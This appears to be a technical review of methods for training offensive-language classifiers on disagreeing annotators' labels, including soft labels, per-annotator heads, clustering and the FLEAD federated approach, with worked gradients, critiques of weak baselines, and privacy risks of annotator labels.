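Soft-label training uses how the annotators divided and ignores who they were. If p_i(c) is the share of annotators who gave comment i the label c, and q_i(c) is the model's probability for that label, the loss is

−Σ_i Σ_c p_i(c) log q_i(c).

If two of three annotators called a comment offensive, the loss is lowest, at about 0.64, when the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.67. A probability of 0.95 raises the loss to about 1.03. Training on the majority label would instead push the probability towards 1.

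A model can learn the same thing from individual labels without annotator identifiers as from soft labels. If the comment appears three times in the training data, twice as offensive and once as not offensive, its total loss is −2 ln q − ln(1 − q), exactly three times the soft-label loss. The only difference is that comments with more annotators count for more. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a variant that picks one of a comment's labels at random in each pass through the data, and shows that on average this also minimises the soft-label loss, with extra randomness where annotators disagree more.

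The methods leave different information available after training:

| Method | What it can report about a new comment |
|---|---|
| Majority-label training | One answer |
| Ensemble, multi-label or multi-task | A prediction for each annotator |
| AART or user token | A prediction for each annotator |
| Soft-label training | The expected share who would object, but not who |

The methods that predict individual labels work only for annotators in the training data. A new annotator needs a new head or embedding, and some labels to train it on. If the operator publishes only the result of the final vote, the individual views are also lost in practice.

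Some methods use individual annotators' labels in training but treat disagreement as error rather than as a difference of view. Xu and Jurgens describe an older family of methods that uses records of who gave each label to estimate how often each annotator makes mistakes, then uses those estimates to infer one hidden true label per item.

### Results on Gab and Reddit posts

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues first tested their designs on the Gab Hate Corpus, which 18 annotators labelled. They repeatedly trained on four fifths of the posts and tested on the rest. The F1 scores below appear to be for the "hate" class alone, not macro-F1, because they match the precision and recall reported beside them.

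| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label baseline | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | not tested | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than a baseline trained only on majority labels, but only by about two points. The ensemble took nearly eight times as long to train as the baseline and did worse. Its models were trained on an average of about 3,850 posts each, some on far fewer, while the baseline was trained on all of the training posts.

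The comparison slightly understates what the individual models can do. The final vote includes predictions for all 18 annotators, but the label it has to match usually comes from only three. Even a model that predicted all 18 perfectly would sometimes be marked wrong because those three were not typical of the group.

The baseline and the multi-task model labelled 1,945 posts differently. In 58% of these cases, the baseline wrongly labelled a harmless post as hateful, often because the post contained a slur or named a social group. The multi-task model also made mistakes. All the annotators who labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the model's heads predicted that label, so the vote was "not hate".

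The researchers did not test the baseline on predicting individual labels, which they note is a different task from predicting the majority label. The higher scores for individual labels therefore do not show that the multi-task model predicts individuals better than the baseline does.

Results were mixed on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by 82 annotators. The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of six emotions. The multi-task model beat the baseline on joy and sadness but did worse on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and six had fewer than 100. Annotators marked only 1.6% of comments as expressing fear, so someone with 100 labels would have supplied about two examples of it. Some heads had no positive examples.

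When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model scored higher on four of the six emotions. The differences were at most about two points, and the two models' scores overlapped across repeated runs. The improvement also came from leaving out more than a third of the annotators, which is self-defeating if the aim is to preserve everyone's judgements.

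### Predicting how much people disagree

The multi-task design had a clearer advantage in showing which posts were contested. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the disagreement about a post as

n₁n₀ / n²,

where n₁ annotators called it hateful, n₀ did not and n is the total. The value is 0 for a unanimous post, 0.22 for a two-to-one split and 0.25 for an even one. Applying the same formula to the model's separate predictions gives an estimate of disagreement for posts that nobody has labelled.

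On the Gab Hate Corpus, these estimates correlated better with actual disagreement than two common measures of a single classifier's uncertainty: the probability it assigned to its answer, and the variation in its answers when the researchers repeatedly switched off random parts of the network. On GoEmotions, the multi-task estimates were also better for every emotion, except for joy when all 82 annotators were included.

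The estimates were also useful for finding errors. They averaged 0.049 for posts where the multi-task model matched the majority label and 0.170 for posts where it did not. A moderation service could send posts with high estimates to human reviewers.

A model needs separate outputs to predict which annotators would object, but not to predict how much disagreement there would be. The researchers also trained a model with one output to predict the amount of disagreement directly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual disagreement, about the same as for the multi-task and multi-label models.

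### Heads or embeddings

Later comparisons have been less favourable to separate heads. Sarumi and colleagues tested several methods on seven datasets, scoring them by macro-F1 on individual labels. The user token beat the multi-task model on all seven, by 1.9 to 6.2 points. On the Gab Hate Corpus it scored 76.5, against 70.5 for the multi-task model and 68.5 for a text-only model. On three datasets the multi-task model did worse than the text-only model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the multi-task model used a different encoder.

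The user-token model's lead over the text-only model shrank when Sarumi and colleagues combined the predictions for individual annotators and compared them with majority labels. The user-token model scored 69.7 on the Gab Hate Corpus and the text-only model 67.5, but the text-only model scored higher on two other datasets. A score against the majority label can therefore fail to reflect most of what a model has learned about individuals.

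Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with a multi-task model and a majority-label baseline on three datasets of offensive tweets, irony and toxic tweets. They computed F1 in two ways. The annotator-level score is the average of each annotator's own macro-F1, so everyone counts equally. The global score pools all the labels, so people who labelled more count for more. For the offensive tweets, which had 819 annotators, the results were:

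| Model | Annotator-level F1 | Global F1 | F1, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label baseline | 66.8 | 72.0 | 78.6 |
| Multi-task | 61.9 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| AART | 69.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |

On all three datasets, the multi-task model beat the baseline when the score gave more weight to prolific annotators, but lost when it weighted everyone equally. This suggests that separate heads worked well for annotators with many labels and badly for those with few. AART had the highest annotator-level score on all three datasets, although its lead on irony was only about one point. When Mokhberian and colleagues combined the individual predictions into a single answer, all three methods matched the majority label about equally well.

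They also checked whether the methods predicted dissenters' labels as accurately as other annotators' labels. On the offensive tweets, the baseline's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority and everyone else. AART and the multi-task model each reduced this gap to 7 points. Accuracy also differed between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and the rest, by 14 points for the multi-task model and 6 for AART.

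In a much larger comparison, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms, including the multi-task model, on 46 datasets. Within a dataset, prediction errors were not significantly higher for annotators with fewer labels, but they were for annotators who disagreed more with others. The squared error rose by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. For yes-or-no predictions, that would mean about 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels.

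These findings are compatible. Lowmanstone and colleagues averaged over many algorithms, most of which do not have separate heads, and gave less weight to annotators with few test labels because their scores are less reliable. Such an average might not show a weakness specific to separate heads. Sarumi and colleagues also found that the benefit of modelling annotators grew with the number of labels per person, but on most datasets it levelled off after a couple of hundred. Beyond that point, extra labels would do little to improve predictions for a dissenter whose views are harder to infer from other people's.

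### Grouping annotators who agree

Another way to help annotators with few labels is to pool them with people who label similarly. *Beyond Majority Voting*, a study from May 2026, tests this on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, with 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. The method groups annotators by their labels alone and needs no information about their backgrounds:

1. For each pair of annotators, take the items that both labelled and compute how far they agree, using Cohen's kappa. (For emotions, where one text can have several labels, the study measures the overlap between the two sets of labels.)
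2. Subtract the agreement from 1 to obtain a distance, and use k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, to divide the annotators into clusters. The number of clusters is the smallest number of annotators that any item has, usually three.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster to give each item one label per cluster. An additional annotator breaks ties, except in the emotion data, where the cluster keeps all the labels.
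4. Train an ensemble, multi-label or multi-task model as before, with clusters in place of annotators, and let the clusters vote on the final answer.

Eleven people labelled the sentiment of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin. One of them labelled 7,982 tweets and another only 676. In an ensemble, the models trained on these two people's labels have equal votes, although one was trained on far less data. The method grouped the annotators into clusters of three, three and five people, with 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 labelled tweets respectively. This removed the smallest training sets, but one cluster still covered only about a tenth of the training data.

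Clustering applied to only 15 of the 40 datasets. In the others the whole team labelled every item, so each annotator counted as a cluster. On the 15 datasets, ensembles of individual models did worse than the majority-label baseline in eight cases, and ensembles of clusters in four. *Beyond Majority Voting* attributes the weak results of individual models to uneven workloads, which fits the findings on the Gab Hate Corpus and GoEmotions. The baseline's average macro-F1 across the 15 datasets was 52.7, and the other averages were:

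| Design | One model or output per annotator | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| Multi-label | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Multi-task | 57.2 | 64.1 |

More than four fifths of the multi-task model's improvement came from three sentiment datasets. On the six hate speech datasets with clusters, its average rose only from 71.5 to 72.1.

Across 13 hate speech datasets, the study reports an average score of 61.2 for majority-label training and 73.9 for the multi-task model. Seven of these datasets involved no clustering, so the gap mostly reflects the choice between majority labels and separate outputs. Zulu also has a large effect on the gap, since majority-label training scored 21.0 on it and the multi-task model 89.7. Without Zulu, the gap shrinks from 12.7 points to 8.0.

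Some of the baselines seem to have failed to learn. If a classifier gives every text the most common of three labels, and that label has a share s of the data, its macro-F1 is

(1/3) × 2s / (1 + s).

In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of tweets are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would score 26.5, which is exactly what the baseline scored. The baselines for Kinyarwanda and Nigerian Pidgin sentiment also score close to what a model would get by always choosing the most common label, and the baseline for English hate speech, which has two classes, matches the equivalent figure. The other methods sometimes failed in the same way, as the multi-task model apparently did on Amharic sentiment. The researchers used the same training settings throughout and acknowledge that different tasks and methods may need different ones. A gap of 30 or 40 points may therefore show that one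 model was badly trained rather than that majority labels lack the necessary information.

Some of the study's figures also conflict. It gives the baseline for Yoruba sentiment as 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would get the lower score. The study also reports the clustered ensemble's score for Tigrinya hate speech as both 64.0 and 73.7. With the higher score, clusters would have beaten the baseline on that dataset instead of losing to it. The results for Swahili emotions are missing, so the results cover 39 datasets instead of 40.

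Clustering also loses some of the detail that separate outputs keep. The trained model can predict how a cluster would label an item, but the vote within each cluster discards dissenting judgements, just as ordinary majority labelling does.

### Do soft labels work better?

*Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict soft labels, which represent the spread of annotators' labels, alongside the usual single label. The broadest comparison, *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026), tried 14 training methods on six datasets and got the best results from training on soft labels or on disaggregated labels. Training on disaggregated labels treats each annotator's label as a separate example (*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, 2026). Without annotator identifiers, this is almost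 the same as training on soft labels, so it is unsurprising that the two did similarly well.

Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, a study presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, compared soft labels with majority labels and with an ensemble. They used four datasets and two encoders, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Soft labels gave the highest macro-F1 in seven of the eight combinations, but the highest accuracy in only three. The results with RoBERTa-large were:

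| Dataset | Macro-F1, majority labels | Macro-F1, ensemble | Macro-F1, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus (hate speech) | 48.6 | 47.8 | 72.3 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 61.2 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| EPIC (irony) | 66.8 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Stance detection (news articles) | 45.6 | 59.2 | 61.1 |

The gain on the Gab Hate Corpus again depends on a baseline that had barely learned the task. About 91.5% of the test posts were not hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would give a macro-F1 of 47.8. The ensemble got that score with both encoders, and the majority-label model got it with BERT-large. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a majority-label baseline on the same corpus that had an F1 of 57.3 for hate speech, which corresponds to a macro-F1 of roughly 76. The two studies tested on different posts, but the comparison makes it doubtful that soft labels are worth 24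 points. Soft labels may have kept the model from always giving the same answer, since a post that one annotator in three called hateful still provides some evidence of hate. On irony, where the baseline had learned something, the gains were 2.6 points with RoBERTa-large and 4.2 with BERT-large.

Soft labels should have a clearer advantage in predicting how annotators divide. Muscato and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual distributions are identical. Soft labels had the lowest divergence in all eight combinations. On irony with RoBERTa-large, for example, the divergence was 0.134 with soft labels and 0.655 with majority labels.

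The size of these improvements is uncertain. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the BERT-large baseline labelled every post "not hateful" with an average confidence of 95%. Most annotators gave most posts that label, so its divergence from their labels should have been small. A rough calculation gives less than half the reported 0.694. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found a more modest benefit across three datasets of images and text. Soft-label training reduced another measure of divergence by 32% on average, with accuracy at least as high as with ordinary labels.

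Muscato and colleagues excluded every item with tied annotator votes so that all the methods could train on the same data. *Perspectives in Play* acknowledges that these items contain valuable information about different perspectives. Soft labels also have the most to add on tied items, because they can record an even split when there is no majority label.

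## How does federated learning work when each annotator is a client?

Unlike the methods described so far, federated learning does not need everyone's labels in one place. FLEAD treats each annotator as a client and merges the annotators' models into one. Under simple conditions, this is equivalent to training on soft labels.

### Training without collecting the data

Researchers at Google developed federated learning for mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, point out that what people type on a phone is useful for training a model to suggest the next word, but includes passwords and private messages. In federated learning, each phone is a client. It downloads the current model, trains it on its owner's text and uploads only the result. A server combines the results from many phones and sends out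 the improved model.

Training works by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose client k holds n_k of the n training examples, and F_k is the model's average loss on them. One round with a single step per client is

w_k = w − η∇F_k(w) for each client k,

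w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k,

where w stands for all the model's parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Because every client starts from the same w, the result is identical to one step on the pooled data.

Phones have slow connections, so exchanging models after every step would take too long. FedAvg lets each client take many steps before the server averages the models. McMahan and colleagues found that this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

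Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can also produce a model that performs badly. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones. This is why each round of FedAvg begins by giving all the clients the same model.

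Federated learning alone does not preserve annotators' disagreements. In *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification*, Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2024) treated each of several datasets as a client, so that social media companies could cooperate without exchanging posts. They trained one model per dataset, averaged the models once with equal weights, and trained the averaged model further on a fifth of one dataset's training data. Each post had a single label, so the training used no information about individual annotators.

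### FLEAD, round by round

To run FLEAD, Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Exploiting Annotators' Disagreements in Natural Language Processing*, start with a pre-trained language model and n annotators. Round t has three steps:

1. Each annotator's copy of the model trains on the texts D_i that annotator i labelled, with that annotator's labels L_i: w_i(t) = train(w(t−1); D_i, L_i).
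2. The server averages all the copies with equal weight: w(t) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i(t).
3. The server overwrites every copy with the average, w(t), and the next round begins.

If a parameter has the values 0.30, 0.40 and −0.10 in three annotators' copies after training, all three copies start the next round with the average, 0.20. The same averaging applies to every parameter in the encoder and the classification layer.

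When training ends, FLEAD has one model and, unlike a multi-task model, no component that belongs to a particular annotator. The copies do differ for a moment in each round, after they have trained and before the server averages them, but the method does not keep them. (Personalised variants of federated learning do keep some parameters for each client.)

Each annotator's copy of the model trains for a long time between averages. On the Gab Hate Corpus, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used 20 rounds of 10 epochs each, where an epoch is one pass through an annotator's data. The average annotator has about 3,850 training labels, and each step uses 32 of them, so a copy takes about 1,200 steps before the server averages it with the others. For a set of tweets by members of parliament, the researchers used 10 rounds of 25 epochs.

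Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues compare annotators to federated clients whose data contain the labels in somewhat different proportions. But annotators who disagree pose a harder problem, because they give different labels to the same text. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, calls this concept shift and attributes it to personal preferences. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of cultures that label similar behaviour differently. A single model that sees only the text cannot match two conflicting labels, and the 2019 survey concludes that clients may need their own models in such cases.

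### What averaging does to a two-to-one split

Consider a comment that annotators A and B call offensive and C does not, so that its labels are {1,1,0}. Let z be the model's score for the comment and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the resulting probability of "offensive". For an annotator whose label is y, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to the score is

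∂ℓ/∂z = p − y.

This is p − 1 for A and for B, and p for C. The average is

[(p − 1) + (p − 1) + p] / 3 = p − 2/3.

The gradient for a parameter w has an additional factor, ∂z/∂w, which is the effect of that parameter on the score z. All three copies start the round with the same parameters, so this factor is the same for each annotator and the average gradient is (p − 2/3) × ∂z/∂w.

Soft-label training gives the same gradient. With a soft label of 2/3, its loss is −(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to z is also p − 2/3. Both methods therefore draw the model towards a probability of 0.67:

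| Current p | Derivative for A and B (each) | Derivative for C | Average | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.17 | p rises |
| 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | no change |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | p falls |

At 0.67, C's pull is twice as strong as A's or B's, but there are two of them, so the forces balance.

The same argument applies to every comment and to any number of classes. If all the annotators label every item, and each copy takes one step of plain gradient descent on all its data per round, FLEAD is soft-label training with the labels stored in different places. Swapping A's and C's labels on this comment would leave the average gradient unchanged, so it would not matter which annotator gave which label.

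### The effect of long local training

FLEAD can differ from soft-label training on such data only because each annotator's copy of the model trains for many steps between averages. The copies move apart during those steps, so their later updates are computed from different parameters. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) describes this as local drift, where a client's copy gets closer to the best model for that client's data alone as it takes more steps.

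Averaging model copies that have diverged may not give the model that minimises the clients' combined loss. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) shows, for a simplified class of losses, that the local training that speeds up learning can also change the solution it converges to. When each annotator is a client and labels every item, the combined loss is the soft-label loss. Long local training may therefore move FLEAD away from 0.67, which represents the annotators' actual split.

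Averaging the annotators' models can exaggerate the majority's view. Suppose that after local training, A's and B's copies give the comment a probability of 0.95 and C's copy gives it 0.05. The average of these probabilities is 0.65, but FLEAD averages parameters. If only a linear classification layer has changed, this amounts to averaging the scores, which are 2.94, 2.94 and −2.94. Their average is 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. If the copies trained until they gave 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the averaged model would give 0.82. The exaggeration grows as the individual copies become more confident.

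FLEAD changes the encoder too, so its behaviour is harder to predict. Drift could also be useful, because each copy has time to learn patterns in one person's labels, and the average may retain something that soft labels would miss. When Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues divided the labels among the clients at random, scores fell somewhat, which is a hint of this effect. With a single step per round on fully labelled data, a random division would have made no difference.

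The researchers also compared the model's probabilities with the annotators' soft labels to see whether the model reflected their disagreement. On all 11 datasets they report, FLEAD's probabilities were closer to the soft labels than those of a model trained on majority labels. They did not compare FLEAD with a model trained on soft labels, so the result does not show whether the federated procedure offers any benefit over training on soft labels directly.

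### Equal weights and weights by amount of data

The original FedAvg weights each client in proportion to its data (n_k/n), while FLEAD gives every annotator equal weight. The two rules are the same if everyone labels everything, but in many datasets workloads differ enormously. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that the annotators of GoEmotions labelled between 3 and 4,800 comments each. Weighting by data would give the most active annotator's copy of the model 1,600 times the weight of the least active one's. A dissenter's influence would then depend on how much they had labelled, ranging from almost none to more than an equal share.

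Equal weights seem fairer to annotators who label only occasionally, since each person counts once. The risk is that a copy trained on three labels counts as much as any other, even though it has mostly fit those three comments and learned very little about its annotator's views.

In practice, equal weights may not give annotators equal influence. If every copy trains for the same number of epochs, an annotator with ten times as many labels takes ten times as many steps, and that copy moves further from the shared starting point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, show that FedAvg then behaves as if client i had the weight

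a_i τ_i / Σ_j a_j τ_j,

where a_i is the weight that the server assigns to the client and τ_i is the client's number of steps. With equal server weights, influence is proportional to the amount of data after all. With weights by data, it is proportional to the square of that amount.

Suppose A and B have 1,000 labels each and C has only 100. All three labelled the comment with the labels {1,1,0}. If the learning rate is small, and the model is flexible enough to fit this comment separately from the others, it is drawn towards these probabilities of "offensive":

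| Server's weights | One step per round, using all of an annotator's data | Same number of epochs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| By amount of data | 0.67 | 0.95 |

If each client takes one step per round and all clients have equal weight, A's update averages over 1,000 labels and C's over 100, so each of C's labels counts ten times as much as one of A's. C's label then prevails on this comment, with 10/12 of the total weight. If clients instead train for the same number of epochs, C takes a tenth as many steps as A, and every label has the same weight. Also weighting each client's update by its number of labels makes each of A's labels count ten times as much as one of C's.

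FLEAD gives every annotator equal weight and the same number of epochs, so of the four cases it is closest to the one in which every label counts equally. The match is approximate because the formula assumes that each copy moves only a short distance per round. Once a copy has nearly settled on the best model for its own data, further steps hardly change it, so when local training is long, prolific annotators probably have a smaller advantage than the formula implies.

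Wang, Liu and colleagues propose dividing each client's change by its number of steps before averaging, so that each client would have the weight the server chose for it. An organisation could then choose whether to count people equally or labels equally. Neither choice would specifically protect a minority opinion. If one annotator in five objects to a kind of remark and all five do the same amount of work, either choice draws the model towards predicting a 0.20 probability of objection.

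### What one averaged probability can show

Suppose training succeeds completely and the final model gives a new comment a probability of 0.67. A moderator can see that the comment is probably disputed but, as with any soft label, can't see who would object or whether those people share a nationality or religion.

The probability also does not show why annotators disagree. A careless click, an ambiguous sentence and a lasting difference in values all have the same effect on the average. If a comment is unlike anything in the training data, the model may be uncertain and give it an intermediate probability even though every annotator would judge it alike.

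Most moderation systems eventually need a decision, and they usually call a comment offensive if its probability is above 0.5. This gives the majority's answer, just as training on majority labels would. The comment at 0.67 becomes "offensive", and remarks at 0.20 always become "not offensive". A lower threshold, such as 0.15, would catch remarks that one annotator in five objects to. But it would count every annotator's objection equally, so an operator could not use it to give more weight to the people a remark is about.

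### The cost of a model for every annotator

FLEAD needs a separate model in memory for each annotator, which Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues name as a main limitation. They could not run it with the large version of their language model, about three times the size of the standard one, on the Gab Hate Corpus (18 annotators) or ConvAbuse (eight annotators). *Beyond Majority Voting* mentions a sentiment dataset with more than 1,400 annotators and a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000. If each model took up one gigabyte, 8,000 models would need eight terabytes of memory.

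An organisation that holds all the labels can avoid most of this by training one annotator's copy of the model, adding its parameters to a running total and reusing the memory for the next annotator. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues suggest a similar technique for future work.

Training time also increases, but it depends more on the number of labels than on the number of annotators. Posts in the Gab Hate Corpus have 3.13 labels on average, so an epoch over everyone's labels has about three times as many examples as one over the majority labels. If every annotator labelled every post, the time would grow in proportion to the number of annotators. After training, FLEAD takes no more computation to use than an ordinary classifier, whereas an ensemble for the same corpus has to run 18 models on each new post.

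Upload time and hardware would become constraints if annotators really trained the models on their own computers. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most about one megabyte per second. At that speed, sending a one-gigabyte model takes 17 minutes, and 20 rounds take more than five hours. Each annotator would also need a machine that can train a language model, and organisers cannot expect most paid online annotators to have one.

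### Privacy when the labels are the secret

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues list data privacy among FLEAD's benefits, since the data can stay on each annotator's device. Their experiments did not test this, because they simulated the clients with datasets whose labels had all been collected already. They had created one of these datasets themselves, and its annotators met to settle ties. With data like these, federated learning can combine judgements, but there is no privacy for it to protect.

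In a real system with annotators as clients, the labels would be the private data, because a person's judgements about remarks on religion, abortion or immigration can reveal a good deal about their beliefs. The comments would usually not be secret from the organiser, who chose them and sent them out.

An update can expose a label through the derivative p − y. Most classifiers add a constant, called a bias, to the score of every text, and for a single comment the gradient of the loss with respect to that constant is p − y. The server can compute p because it sent out the model. If p is 0.67, a gradient of −0.33 means the annotator chose "offensive", and 0.67 means "not offensive". An update based on many comments combines their gradients, but *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) describes several methods that infer labels from the gradients of whole batches.

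Whoever runs a FLEAD server would not need such methods, because in every round the server receives a copy of the model that has trained for at least ten epochs on one person's labels. They could run the original comments through that copy to recover many of the labels, or run new comments through it to predict what the annotator thinks of them, so the copy most useful for preserving a dissenter's view would also expose that view.

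Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that a server can see only the sum of the clients' updates. It would suit FLEAD, which uses only the average. With few annotators, though, secure aggregation provides little privacy. If there are three, any one of them can subtract their own contribution and obtain the average of the other two.

Averages over larger groups can also leak information. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (November 2026) showed that one participant could recover other participants' training sentences word for word from averaged updates. They attacked models that generate text, and each client contributed a single gradient per round, so their results do not carry over directly to FLEAD, which uses classifiers and long local training. According to *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022),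 multiple local steps make an attack harder, chiefly because the server cannot see the intermediate versions of the model, but the paper also presents an attack that reconstructs data despite them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025). It says that reconstructing training data from updates is difficult and works for only a fraction of the data, but that organisations should not assume the updates are anonymous.

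Security measures could also exclude honest annotators who regularly disagree with everyone else. A malicious client can sabotage a shared model by training its copy on false data. The EDPS notes that a common defence is to look for updates that differ statistically from the rest, and some systems exclude the suspicious ones. FLEAD does not do this, but an open system with annotators as clients might have to, and an honest dissenter's updates could look much like an attacker's.

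## Does federated training beat training on the majority label?

FLEAD had a higher macro-F1 than majority-label training in every comparison Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues ran, by up to 27 points. The largest gaps, on offensive and hateful text, are misleading because the majority-label models had learned almost nothing. Elsewhere, little of FLEAD's advantage depended on giving each annotator a separate client.

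### Datasets and training

The researchers tested FLEAD on 12 classification tasks from five datasets:

| Dataset | Language | Texts | Annotators | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiMP | English, Spanish, Greek | 471, 418, 491 | 3, 5, 3 | Whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral |
| EmoEvent | English, Spanish | 7,303, 8,223 | 3 per tweet | Whether a tweet is offensive, whether it shows emotion, and which emotion |
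| TASS 2018 | Spanish | 2,000 | 2 | Whether a news article is suitable for advertising |
| Gab Hate Corpus | English | 27,655 | 18 | Whether a post is hate speech |
| ConvAbuse | English | 6,837 | 8 | Whether a message to a chatbot is abusive |

The researchers created SentiMP for the study from tweets that British, Spanish and Greek members of parliament wrote in 2021. The annotators, a mix of students, academics and other professionals, labelled 500 tweets per language. The researchers dropped every tweet that any annotator had called indeterminate, which removed 82 of the Spanish tweets but only nine of the Greek ones, so the remaining tweets are clearer than the original sample. Annotators gave opposite labels, positive and negative, to between 6% and 10% of the tweets.

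Plaza-del-Arco, Strapparava and colleagues (2020) collected tweets for *EmoEvent* about eight topics in the news in April 2019, including the fire at Notre-Dame and the political crisis in Venezuela. Crowd workers in the United States labelled the English tweets, and workers in Spain labelled the Spanish ones. The paper's definition of offensive language covered insults, threats and "bad words".

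For each task, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used two small encoders, one multilingual and one specialised in that task's language. They compared FLEAD with majority-label training and with the ensemble, multi-label and multi-task designs. They trained every model five times but reported only the average score, not the spread, so it is hard to tell whether small differences are real.

All the models trained for the same number of epochs, between 200 and 300. Because FLEAD uses every annotator's labels, it processed about three times as many examples as the baseline on the Gab Hate Corpus.

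### Scores on offensive, hateful and abusive text

With the multilingual encoder, the results for offensive, hateful and abusive text were:

| Task | Measure | Always "not offensive" | Majority labels | Multi-task | FLEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoEvent, English | Macro-F1 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| | Accuracy | 92.9 | 92.8 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | Macro-F1 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
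| | Accuracy | 91.6 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Macro-F1 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| | Accuracy | 90.7 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| ConvAbuse | Macro-F1 | 46.3 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| | Accuracy | 86.4 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 81.4 |

FLEAD had the highest macro-F1 on all four tasks, but it beat the multi-task model on the Gab Hate Corpus by only 0.2 points. On the three English tasks, it was less accurate than a program that labels every text as not offensive, though accuracy is a poor measure when offensive texts are so rare.

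On the other eight tasks, FLEAD scored 2.3 to 13.8 points higher in macro-F1 than majority-label training. The gaps were smallest on the emotion tasks, such as identifying the emotion in an English tweet (41.2 against 38.9), and largest on the Spanish tweets by members of parliament. Averaged over all 12 tasks, FLEAD scored 4.4 points higher than the multi-task model.

### Baselines that found almost nothing

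On EmoEvent and the Gab Hate Corpus, the models trained on the majority label scored almost the same as a model that always answers "not offensive" would, so they had learned little.

Suppose a two-class model never correctly identifies an offensive text. Its F1 on the offensive class is then zero. All of its correct answers are inoffensive texts, so if its accuracy is a, its F1 on the inoffensive class is 2a / (2a + (1 − a)), or 2a / (1 + a). Macro-F1 is the average of the two:

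macro-F1 = a / (1 + a).

Putting the baselines' accuracies into this formula gives:

- English EmoEvent: 0.928 / 1.928 = 0.481
- Spanish EmoEvent: 0.919 / 1.919 = 0.479
- Gab Hate Corpus: 0.902 / 1.902 = 0.474

All three results match the reported macro-F1 scores. The English EmoEvent test set has 1,447 tweets, of which about 103 are offensive by majority vote. The baseline seems to have found none of these, since correctly identifying just one in each run would have raised its macro-F1 by about 0.9 points.

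(Two of the reported figures look slightly wrong. A model cannot be more accurate than one that always answers "not offensive" unless it finds some offensive texts. On Spanish EmoEvent, finding enough of them to reach 91.9% would have raised the macro-F1 above 50. On the Gab Hate Corpus, always answering "not hateful" should score 47.6 at an accuracy of 90.7%, not 46.2.)

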